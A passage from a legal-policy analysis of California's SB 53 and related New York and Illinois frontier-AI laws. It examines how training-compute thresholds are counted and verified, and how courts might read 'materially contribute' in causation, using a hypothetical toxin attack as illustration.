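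Newsom signed SB 53 with the same 10^26 threshold that he had criticized a year earlier. The main change was in what the threshold triggered, which is consistent with Heim and Koessler's argument about light duties.

### Which models are over the line

In April 2025, about two publicly available models had used more than 10^26 operations, the American threshold, and about 30 had used more than 10^25, the EU's threshold, according to Epoch figures cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The two were probably Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts still counted only a few models above 10^26, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major labs would probably cross that threshold soon.

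These are estimates, and for models with undisclosed training details they can be wrong by a factor of two or more. An analyst typically multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached and the length of the run. Suppose a company used 100,000 H100s for 30 days, and each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. The model isn't covered if the chips averaged 30 percent of their top speed, because the run took about 7.8 × 10^25 operations, but it is covered if they averaged 50 percent, which brings the total to 1.3 × 10^26. An outsider might learn the number of chips from a press release, but the company is unlikely to publish the share of top speed they reached.

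The company knows how much compute it used to train a model, so uncertainty about the figure doesn't deprive it of fair notice. The public and the attorney general have less information, and this seems unlikely to improve soon. Public estimates of training compute are largely missing for the closed models of 2026, whose weights the developers keep private.

Newer models don't always use more compute. In September 2025 Epoch concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, though GPT-5 did better on most tests. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and put much more effort into the later stage of training, where a model practices solving problems and learns from its successes. Epoch thought the drop in compute was probably temporary, because the later stage would soon need a lot of compute too. Epoch's comparison alone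 doesn't show whether GPT-5 used more than 10^26 operations.

If trends continue, the threshold will no longer cover only a few models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. As an alternative, it examines a relative threshold, which would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast under that rule is a steady 14 to 16 models. But a relative threshold would give companies less notice, since a rival's secret training run could change whether their own model was covered.

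### Distillation and thinking time

While more models cross the line, the models just below it are getting better. The Reason Foundation's commentary uses an estimate that the efficiency of training algorithms doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in October 2026 could match a model that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order with only about 2 × 10^25. A 2024 study by Epoch put the doubling time for language models at about eight months, which would lower the figure to about 4 × 10^24, below even the EU's threshold.

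Distillation is a faster way to build a capable model with less computing. A developer asks a strong model many questions, records its answers and reasoning, and trains a smaller model to produce the same text. The smaller model learns from worked solutions, so it needs far less computing than the strong model did. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere further trained a free Alibaba model on 1,000 questions that a Google model had answered. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations. The resulting model beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on some competition mathematics. Training Alibaba's original model had probably taken a few times 10^24 operations, so the total was still far below 10^26.

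Competition mathematics is a narrow skill. Factual knowledge probably matters more to someone making a nerve agent, and small models generally know fewer facts than large ones. Distillation also needs a strong model to copy. If a large developer covered by SB 53 made that model, the state should already have some warning of what it can do. But the copy may come from a company the law doesn't cover, and it may lack the original's safeguards. The next section discusses whether the original model's computing should count toward the copy's total.

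The same researchers also tested what happens when a model spends more computing on each answer. Whenever their model was about to stop, they inserted the word "Wait", which made it keep working. Its score on a 30-question mathematics exam rose from 15 to 17. This was a small gain on a small test, but it required no extra training compute. Developers get larger gains by training models to reason at length, or by having them make many attempts and choose the best.

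Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. The paper surveys earlier work and doesn't test the lower figure, which is best read as an illustration. Ansari is right, though, that the EU's threshold and Biden's order ignored the computing a model does when it is used, and the three state laws ignore it too.

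Before reasoning models appeared, Heim and Koessler had a good answer to this kind of objection. They cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. But larger models also benefit from such improvements, sometimes more, so Heim and Koessler expected that ranking models by training compute would still roughly match their order by capability.

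A law that aims to cover the most capable models may only need training compute to rank models in the right order of capability. GPT-5 is evidence against relying on compute even for that, since it ranked above a model that had probably used more. Ranking isn't enough for a law concerned with whether a model can help kill more than 50 people, because a model can be well behind the leaders and still be dangerous. A developer could sell a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and let customers choose whether it works on a problem for a minute or a day. The model would be outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model at either setting.

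## Which computing counts toward the line

Honest engineers could arrive at different compute totals for the same model, so a model that falls below the threshold at 9 × 10^25 operations might exceed it under another count. Developers build a modern model in stages over many months, sometimes starting from another company's work, and they use a lot of computing on training runs and text that they later discard. SB 53 has one sentence on which of this computing to count.

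### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a company trains a model on 25,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the company achieves only 35 percent of that speed. (Meta reported around 40 percent for the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model.)

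25,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.8 × 10^25 operations

The other method starts from the model and needs no information about the chips:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes, each a little less than a word on average. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per weight per token. If the company's model has 700 billion weights and trained on 16.2 trillion tokens, this method also gives 6.8 × 10^25 operations.

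Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls this the standard formula, and it matches published figures well. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, the total Meta reported. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights, but each token passes through only about 37 billion of them. Using the smaller number gives 3.3 × 10^24, in line with the total Rahman lists, while using the larger one gives a result 18 times too high.

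The two methods can also give different totals for the same run. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. This can raise the work from six operations per weight per token to about eight without improving the model. A counter on the chips would then record up to 9.1 × 10^25 operations for the 90-day run, while the formula would still give 6.8 × 10^25. SB 53 refers to the "quantity of computing power" used in training, which on its face includes the repeated work, though engineers usually leave it out.

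Precision makes a bigger difference. A chip can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second. If the company used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, still at 35 percent of top speed, the same chips would perform 1.36 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days. SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations" without naming a precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, and the model would be over the line.

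The 8-bit run is a larger training run because it processes twice as much text, and DeepSeek trained much of its model in 8 bits with little loss of quality. But lawmakers could have weighted operations by their number of bits, as American export rules for AI chips do. Those rules multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. If California did the same, with 16 bits as the standard, the 8-bit run would come to 6.8 × 10^25 operations and the model would be exempt.

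### Later training, discarded runs and merged models

SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by practice.

This rule could put the model from the 90-day run over the line. If the company's later training adds half as much computing again, or 3.4 × 10^25 operations, the total reaches about 1.02 × 10^26, which is 2 percent over. Real models may be in the same range. Rahman cites an Epoch estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which is rough enough that the true total could be on either side of the line.

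With a margin of 2 percent, the details of the count decide the result. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes out attempts at a problem, and the computer then uses those attempts to adjust the weights. Writing the attempts takes about two operations per weight per token, and adjusting the weights takes six. The formula above covers only the adjusting, so a company that applied it to reinforcement learning would miss at least a quarter of the work. It would count 2.55 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.4 × 10^25, get a total of about 9.4 × 10^25, and conclude that SB 53 didn't apply. That would probably be a mistake, since the attempts are plainly part of reinforcement learning, but a company could easily make it in good faith.

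Computing used to generate synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training, is harder to classify. A model with 500 billion weights uses about 10^24 operations to write a trillion tokens, which is 1 percent of the threshold. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the text, a trillion usable tokens take 10^25 operations. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward the European total. SB 53's rule doesn't mention it, but the rule uses the word "include", which California courts usually read as leaving a list open. An attorney general could therefore argue that this computing counts in California too. The developer would reply that generating training data is different from training the model.

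A failed run raises a similar question. Suppose a company trains a model to 3 × 10^25 operations, saves a copy, and continues to 5 × 10^25 before noticing that the model has stopped improving. It returns to the saved copy, changes the settings and continues until that copy's training totals 9 × 10^25 operations, including the first 3 × 10^25. The chips have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but 2 × 10^25 of them were not used to produce the finished weights.

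Those probably don't count, because the finished model was not "trained using" them. The opposite reading is also reasonable, since they belonged to the original training run in any ordinary sense. An abandoned run that shares nothing with the final model is easier to exclude, and so are small experiments to choose the settings. The company's engineers learn from both, but neither trains the model it releases.

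Merging two versions of a model can produce one that is over the line, with almost no additional computing. Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then makes a programming version and a chemistry version, each with a further 1.5 × 10^25. Each version totals 9.5 × 10^25 and is exempt. Engineers sometimes combine such versions by averaging their weights. The merged model draws on the base run and both later stages, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The company could claim that only one version counts, because the rule refers to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular. That argument seems weak, since singular words include the plural under California law.

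### Runs that have only begun

SB 53 also applies before a model reaches the threshold. A "frontier developer" includes a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing to meet the definition. A company that starts a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day.

This gives companies with settled plans early notice, but plans often change. The company in the 90-day example might not know at first how much later training it will do, and decide on the extra 3.4 × 10^25 only after seeing how the model performs. It would become a frontier developer on the day it decided. If its revenue were above $500 million, it would then need a published safety framework, and SB 53 has no grace period. Illinois does give companies time to arrange their audits, 90 days after becoming a large frontier developer, according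 to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

A company that abandons its plan at 7 × 10^25 operations drops out of the definition of a developer, because it has not used more than 10^26 and no longer intends to. A run still in progress is harder to classify. Suppose thieves steal the weights halfway through a run planned for 2 × 10^26, and somebody dies as a result. The company must report the death only if the stolen weights belong to a "frontier model", which the Act defines as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. These weights were trained with 10^26 at most. But under the definition of a developer, a half-trained model already counts as a frontier model, so a cautious company would report the death.

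### Building on another company's model

Many companies start from an open model, whose weights anybody can download, and train it further. If a firm adds 6 × 10^24 operations to another company's open model that took 9.5 × 10^25 to train, the total is 1.01 × 10^26, of which the firm contributed about 6 percent.

SB 53's counting rule includes "the original training run" without specifying who carried it out. Read literally, this means a firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model has a frontier model of its own. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, reads the rule this way and gives Airbnb as an example. Airbnb uses Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and has far more than $500 million in revenue. If it fine-tuned Qwen to answer customers' questions, it might technically become a frontier developer, with the duties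 of a company that builds the most advanced AI. Airbnb might be unable to tell whether it had, because Alibaba did not disclose how much computing it used to train Qwen.

The definition of a frontier developer probably excludes Airbnb. It covers a person who trained a frontier model only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and Airbnb itself would have used a tiny fraction of that. An attorney general could respond that the definition refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original training run. But the person must still have used the computing, and downloading a finished model would not ordinarily count as using 10^26 operations. If it did, the words about the person's own use would add very little to the definition.

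This reading excludes Airbnb but creates a gap. The firm that added 6 × 10^24 operations owns a frontier model but isn't a frontier developer. The company that made the original isn't one either, because its own model used only 9.5 × 10^25 operations. If the improved model helped the man on the train, nobody would have to report the attack to California. Curl worries about the same gap because companies such as Cursor, which makes programming tools, could offer models near the frontier by fine-tuning open ones.

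SB 1047 and the EU set different thresholds for when a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the result. Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that, the original developer kept most of the responsibility. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The Commission presents this figure as an indication that a change is significant, not as a strict rule.

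The table applies the three approaches to the firm above and to a larger case, in which a firm adds 4 × 10^25 operations to an open model that took 2 × 10^26. It uses Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations and the narrower reading of SB 53.

| Approach | 6 × 10^24 added to 9.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 added to 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nobody has duties for the improved model | The original company has duties for its own model; the firm has none |
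| SB 1047 | Nobody; the original was not a covered model | The firm becomes a developer, because it passed the floor |
| EU guidelines | The original company only; the firm added about 6 percent | The original company only; the firm added 20 percent |

The EU's rules cover the original company in the smaller case because their threshold is 10^25 operations. Their one-third rule is awkward, though, because the firm has to know how much computing the original took. If the firm can't know or estimate this, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for an original that counts as posing systemic risk. The firm that added 6 × 10^24 would exceed that figure and become a provider only because the original company kept its figures private.

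A fixed floor like SB 1047's gives companies better notice of whether the law covers them, since a company always knows roughly how much computing it has bought. A proportional threshold grows with the models, whereas somebody has to keep revising a fixed floor. Curl suggests a third approach, which would count all the computing behind a model but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and leave out Airbnb, but it would replace a number with a judgment, and disputes would shift to what counts as substantial.

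SB 53 includes a company's affiliates when it measures revenue, but has no such instruction for computing. If one subsidiary trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and its sister company added 5 × 10^25, the model would be over the line, but each company could claim that it had used too little computing to be a frontier developer. A court would have good reason to reject that argument if the parent had split the work to escape the law, especially since courts must read the Act liberally. It would have been simpler to include affiliates in both the revenue and computing tests.

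### The teacher's computing

In distillation, a "student" model is trained to copy a larger "teacher" model. Under SB 53, the computing used to train the teacher probably doesn't count toward the student's total, because the developer hasn't modified the teacher and the student's weights come from a separate run. However, some developers create the student by removing part of the teacher and retraining what remains. In that case the teacher is a preceding foundation model, so its computing counts.

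Curl argues that California may need to count the teacher's computing toward the student's total, because a developer could otherwise train a powerful teacher, distill it and release only the student. SB 53 would still apply to this developer, because the teacher is itself a frontier model. If the developer has enough revenue, it must have a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using the teacher internally. But it would not have to publish a transparency report on the student or report harm that the student causes. This gap matters because the student is the model that the public can use.

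Adding the teacher's total to every student's would cover too many models. If training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations, every student would be a frontier model, even one small enough to run on a phone. The rule would also be hard to limit. Web pages now contain a lot of chatbot-written text, so almost any new model learns something from earlier ones.

New York's first RAISE Act had a neater solution, which has since been repealed. Its $5 million condition for distilled models was based only on the cost of the student's computing, so nobody had to add the teacher's and student's totals together, and trivial copies were excluded. A company distilling a rival's model would still have needed to know whether the teacher was over the compute threshold, but that is much easier to find out than the exact number of operations used to train it, particularly now that frontier developers have to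 publish transparency reports.

### Who checks the figure

Developers count their own operations, and SB 53 doesn't require them to disclose the total to anyone. A transparency report must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. The Act's ban on misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. A company that falsely announced a total of 9 × 10^25 operations might not break that ban. It would break the law by failing to publish the reports it owed, but someone would have to discover the true total before the law could be enforced.

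*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement of the whole Act will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Tips about compute are a little less likely than tips about other violations, because SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, while the people who know how many chips ran for how long are mostly infrastructure engineers. California's general whistleblower law does protect those engineers if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation.

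An attorney general who has a reason to investigate can do the arithmetic fairly easily. She can subpoena records, and companies that rent out computing keep detailed ones for billing. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. A model trained in 16 bits can't be over the line if its bills show fewer hours than that. The 90-day run used 54 million chip-hours, so an investigator would also need the training logs to see what share of top speed the chips achieved.

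Ansari's study of hardware rates billing records as a tool that governments could use today. Their main weakness is that each provider's records cover only its own customers and leave out companies' private data centers. Software can also recognize AI training from a computer cluster's power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was right 95 percent of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise the work. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are designed for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Purpose-built meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

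That hardware is unnecessary if an independent auditor can read the logs. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but a company that decides it is below the threshold won't hire an auditor. The audits are more likely to catch a company that admits to one frontier model and leaves out another. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two bills, signed by Newsom in September 2026, that set up a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors. These laws make auditors easier to find and trust, but they don't solve the problem of companies that decide they are below the threshold.

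The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 18, 2026) recommends mandatory independent testing and verification at every stage of training and deployment. An evaluator with that access could check the operation count along the way. The plan would also require companies to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

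That disclosure would have the same problem as the compute threshold, because companies would sort their own computing into categories. Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, supports the plan but warns that legislators must define AI research so that companies can't get around it by relabeling their work. None of these proposals is law.

### The Department of Technology's review

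California's legislature expected the definitions to need revision, so the Department of Technology must review "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. The review can cover the counting rule because it is part of the definition of a frontier model. The Department can only recommend changes, although Curl describes it as able to update the definition itself.

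Counting only the main training run would best meet the Department's tests of early notice, simplicity and outside checking, since a company plans that run in advance and buys the chips for it. But it would exempt the 90-day model and reward developers for moving more of their training to the later stages. Counting everything, including synthetic data and teacher models, would close those gaps but fail the Department's tests badly, because a company would often learn that it was over the line only at the end, from somebody else's figures.

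A rule between the narrowest and broadest ways of counting looks most workable. It could count the main training run and the developer's own later training, including the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, but exclude work the developer discarded. A fixed minimum amount of compute could determine who is responsible for a modified model. The state could also ask each developer near the threshold to report its total confidentially and briefly explain how it was calculated. This would require little extra work because SB 53 already has a confidential channel for large developers' risk summaries.

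Such a rule would need a margin of error, and the EU's shows how hard it is to choose one. The Commission's guidelines let a provider use any estimation method that it judges accurate to within 30 percent. At that tolerance, an honest estimate of 9.7 × 10^25 could mean a true total of anywhere from about 6.8 × 10^25 to 1.26 × 10^26. This does less harm in Europe, where passing the threshold creates only a presumption that a company can contest. In California, whether the law applies depends on the total itself. A developer with complete logs should be able to estimate that total to much closer than 30 percent once training is over.

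The Act also directs the Department to align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes, but there is currently no federal number to follow. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a recent Trump administration order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the choice of a compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency.

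The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments on each of the three definitions until June 1, 2026. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August, and the Department does not appear to have published its recommendations by early December.

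## Causation: "materially enabled" and "materially contribute"

Suppose six people spend a year trying to make a toxin and keep failing. One of them describes their method to a frontier model, which points out two errors and explains how to correct them. Two months later the group releases the toxin in a concert hall and kills 60 people. One expert thinks the group would never have found the errors without the model. Another thinks the group would have found both within weeks, because one member used to work in a laboratory.

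The attack had enough victims, happened in one evening and involved expert-level help with a weapon, so the remaining dispute is over how much the model had to do with the deaths. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model or its developer. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois act require that the developer's work with the model "materially contribute" to the harm. None of these texts defines its phrase.

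### Three tests of cause

The strictest test a court could use is but-for cause, under which the model's help counts as a cause of the deaths only if they would not have happened without it. Courts usually start with this test in criminal and civil law.

California juries in injury cases usually hear a different phrase, "substantial factor". It became standard after *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). In that case, a 12-year-old who couldn't swim drowned on a trip with a neighboring family. The jury found the family's parents negligent but found that their negligence had not caused the death. The state's supreme court decided that the old instruction on "proximate cause" had probably misled the jurors, and disapproved it.

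The change was smaller than it sounds, because the substantial-factor test normally includes the but-for test. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), a couple blamed their lawyers for a bad deal when they sold their business, and the same court held that they had to prove they would have done better but for the lawyers' mistakes. The main exception is for two causes that operate at the same time, each sufficient by itself to cause the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house, each is a substantial factor, even though the other alone would have burned it down.

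The loosest test requires only a contribution to the risk of harm. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), a man had died of lung cancer after working around asbestos from several companies, and doctors could not tell whose fibers had started the tumor. The court let his family prove causation by showing that exposure to one company's product was a substantial factor in his *risk* of cancer. The contribution only had to be more than "negligible or theoretical".

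### How the Supreme Court reads causal words

The second expert's doubts resemble the evidence in *Burrage v. United States*, a 2014 U.S. Supreme Court case. Joshua Banka died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Federal law imposed a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" a drug the defendant sold. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a "contributing cause" was enough.

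All nine justices voted to reverse. In his opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia interpreted "results from" to require but-for cause. If someone poisons a man who is already very ill, the poison is a but-for cause of his death if he would have lived without it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States*, the holding applies at least when the drug would not have been enough to kill by itself.

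Scalia wrote in *Burrage* that Congress could have imposed the sentence when a crime "contributes to" a death. The three states used "contribute" in their AI laws, so his reasoning suggests that they did not require but-for cause. He also cited an 1893 Texas case, *Wilson v. State*, that accepted an act as a cause if it "contributed materially" to a result, even though other acts would have produced the same result on their own.

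The opinion also contains the best objection to this kind of test, which is that, taken literally, it covers anything that adds to a result, however little. The government's lawyers said that their version excluded insubstantial causes, but they couldn't say how substantial a cause had to be. Scalia asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50 percent more likely, or 15 percent, or 5, and answered, "Who knows," as quoted by Courthouse News. Justice Samuel Alito did not join this part of the opinion. The word "materially" leaves the same uncertainty in SB 53, but it matters less there because Burrage faced 20 years in prison, whereas a developer that misreads SB 53 faces at most a civil penalty.

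Three months later, in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a looser test. Thousands of people had traded images of a woman's childhood abuse online, and Doyle Paroline had possessed two of them. She sought nearly $3 million from him for lost income and about $500,000 for treatment. Her losses would almost certainly have been the same without him, so a but-for test would have excused him and, by the same logic, nearly everyone else who had the images.

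The majority rejected the but-for test for this reason, but it also refused to make one defendant pay for the whole loss. It told judges to order an amount that fit the defendant's "relative role in the causal process". A commentary in Verdict (2014) calls this an attempt to "split the baby". In 2018 Congress kept the relative-role test but set a fixed minimum of $3,000 per defendant.

The reason for the looser test applies to AI better than the remedy does. If the group had taken a little help from each of five companies' models, and any four would have been enough, every company could say that its own model made no difference. A contribution test prevents this. But a judge can order a defendant who played a small role to pay a small amount, while a company either has to report an incident or doesn't.

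### What the statutes' words most likely mean

A person who corrected the group's method would have contributed to the attack in any ordinary sense, even if somebody else could have done it instead. "Materially contribute" most naturally applies to the model in the same way, covering help that the attackers used and that mattered to the attack. "Materially" excludes help such as translating the group's train tickets.

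A developer's best counterargument comes from California's jury instructions, which define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider "to have contributed to the harm" and that is more than "remote or trivial". That is very close to "materially contribute". The instructions also include an optional sentence saying that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A developer could argue that the legislature adopted the substantial-factor test, including this but-for requirement.

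This argument has merit, but it's probably the weaker one. Legislators who wanted the substantial-factor test could have named it, as New York's did in the first RAISE Act. California's instruction to read SB 53 liberally also favors the looser meaning.

Developers could also argue that the incident-reporting rule requires the model's help to be a but-for cause of the harm. The rule covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and the U.S. Supreme Court has read a nearly identical phrase as requiring but-for cause. However, the definition covers the risk that a developer's work *will materially contribute* to deaths. Once the work has done so, the risk has materialized, and the deaths are part of what materialized. A separate but-for test of the model's help would leave the word "contribute" in the definition with no effect.

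"Materially enabled" has no comparable history in the courts. Enabling people to do something suggests that they couldn't do it before, or at least not easily. The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed used "materially contribute" in its exclusion for other software, so a court would probably have presumed that "enabled" meant something different. The bill's first version, from February 2024, was clearer because it directly compared the attackers' position with and without the model. It covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

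Who benefits from a broad reading of "materially enabled" also depends on how a law uses the phrase. Illinois's SB 3444, as introduced, used "caused or materially enabled" in a liability shield. Developers that published safety documents and followed their safety protocol would not have been liable for critical harms unless they caused those harms intentionally or recklessly. A broader reading would therefore have protected developers from more lawsuits.

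### The toxin attack under each test

Under the but-for test, the attorney general would have to show that the group would probably have failed without the model. If a court found the two experts equally convincing, she would lose.

The fact that there were two errors helps her. Suppose the group had a 60 percent chance of finding each error by itself, that the chances were independent, and that either error alone would have ruined the toxin:

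0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The group would then have had only a 36 percent chance of success without the model, so the model would probably be a but-for cause, even though the group would probably have found either error alone. In practice, such chances are seldom independent, because a member skilled enough to find one error would be more likely to find the other. That would push the figure up toward 60 percent.

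California's substantial-factor test gives the same answer here. The exception for the two fires doesn't apply, because the group never went on to discover the errors itself. If a retired chemist had sent the group the same two corrections on the same day, there would have been two real causes, each sufficient, and the model's help could count even though it wasn't necessary.

The contribution-to-risk test is easy to meet. Even the second expert would probably accept that the corrections made success more likely, since without them the group might have given up or been arrested before succeeding. The group also used both corrections to make the toxin that killed people, so on the most natural reading of "materially contribute", the attack counts whichever expert is right.

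SB 1047's largest penalties also required the developer's *violation* to cause death, injury or property harm, or to create an imminent threat to public safety. If a company had released the model without proper safeguards, a court would have had to decide whether better safeguards would have stopped the group. If the company's only violation was a late audit, that probably caused none of the deaths, however much the model had helped.

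### Three months sooner, or 30 more deaths

Now suppose both experts agree that the group would have succeeded anyway, but three months later. Without the model, the 60 people who died that evening would not have died then, but 60 different people would have died at a later concert. A court that looks only at the number of deaths would conclude that the model made no difference.

Criminal law generally takes the second view. In *People v. Phillips* (1966), a California chiropractor had persuaded the parents of a girl with cancer to give up surgery, and the state's supreme court said murder is never more than "the shortening of life". On that view the model is a but-for cause. It is harder to say that the model "enabled" the attack, since the group could already carry it out. Saving the group three months is probably material in any case, because that is long enough for the police to find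 the group or for its members to quarrel, but saving it an afternoon probably isn't.

The death toll is harder to attribute. If the toxin would have killed 30 people without the model's help but killed 60 with it, the model is a but-for cause of only 30 deaths, below the threshold of more than 50. But SB 53 requires that the developer's work contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, and it has no rule for subtracting those who would have been victims anyway.

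The result should depend on the effect of the model's help. If the model made the toxin stronger, every victim breathed the stronger version, and it's natural to say that the model contributed to all 60 deaths. If the model instead suggested a second concert hall, where 30 of the 60 died, it contributed only to those 30 deaths, and the attack doesn't meet the threshold unless at least 21 other people in that hall were seriously injured.

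| Test | Experts disagree about success | Saved three months | Deaths rose from 30 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Depends on which expert the court believes | Yes, for the people who died that day | Yes for 30 deaths, too few to count |
| California's substantial factor | Same as but-for | Same as but-for | Same as but-for |
| Contribution to a risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone the help put in more danger |
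| "Materially enabled" | Arguable | Probably not | Arguable |
| "Materially contribute" | Probably yes | Probably yes | Yes if the help affected every victim |

Subtracting the expected deaths could exempt very large attacks from reporting. If a group would have killed 1,000 people by itself and killed 1,040 with a model's help, the model would have added only 40 deaths, and that part of the law would not require anyone to report the attack. That is a good reason for a court not to subtract, although a developer would then sometimes have to report an attack that its model made only somewhat worse.

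### New York's clause on other people's crimes

In the toxin attack, six people decided to commit murder. American courts sometimes hold that a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the chain of causation, though usually not if the crime was foreseeable. The first RAISE Act dealt with this expressly. Under the New York State Senate's 2025 text, harm that "an intervening human actor" inflicted did not count as the result of a developer's activities unless three conditions were met:

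- The developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm.
- The other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- Better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The substantial-factor condition would probably have brought back the but-for test, and with it the dispute between the two experts. The word "probable" could have excluded almost every attack. If it means more likely than not, no sensible company would expect releasing a chatbot to result in a mass poisoning, since nearly all users are harmless. A court might well have read the word more loosely, to mean a realistic possibility, but the developer would have had a good argument for the stricter reading.

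The condition on prevention was a sensible protection against liability, since a company that used the best available safeguards shouldn't be blamed because one determined group got past them. But it worked badly in a reporting rule. The first act required a report of any known critical harm, and this clause helped define critical harm. A developer that reported the toxin attack would have been accepting that it could reasonably have prevented the deaths, which companies would have been reluctant to do within 72 hours. The act had other reporting categories, including unauthorized use of a model, but those required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so the same clause could limit them too.

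New York dropped the clause when it adopted California's definitions. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill. The compromise kept several of New York's own provisions, but not this one. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, an attack can count no matter how good the company's safeguards were, provided the risk was foreseeable and material.

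The removal doesn't expose developers to blame for every crime, because the amended act punishes large developers for missing documents or reports, false statements and departures from their own safety frameworks. The first act could have punished a company for releasing a dangerous model, so it mattered whether someone else was responsible for the harm. A surviving clause lets a developer blame "another person, entity, or factor," but that would be a weak defense for failing to report the harm.

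A developer under the newer laws might still argue that a human attacker breaks the chain of causation. This argument fails for weapons, because the listed conduct includes giving *assistance* with them. Legislators must have expected a human to use that assistance, so the human's decision can't by itself take the attack outside the definition.

### Information that was already public

Under a contribution test, a model that recites a published recipe still contributes to an attack that uses it. The exclusion for public information therefore matters a good deal. It brings back a version of the question the experts disagree about, whether the attackers needed the model, but the answer depends on whether the information was available elsewhere, not on whether this group would have found it.

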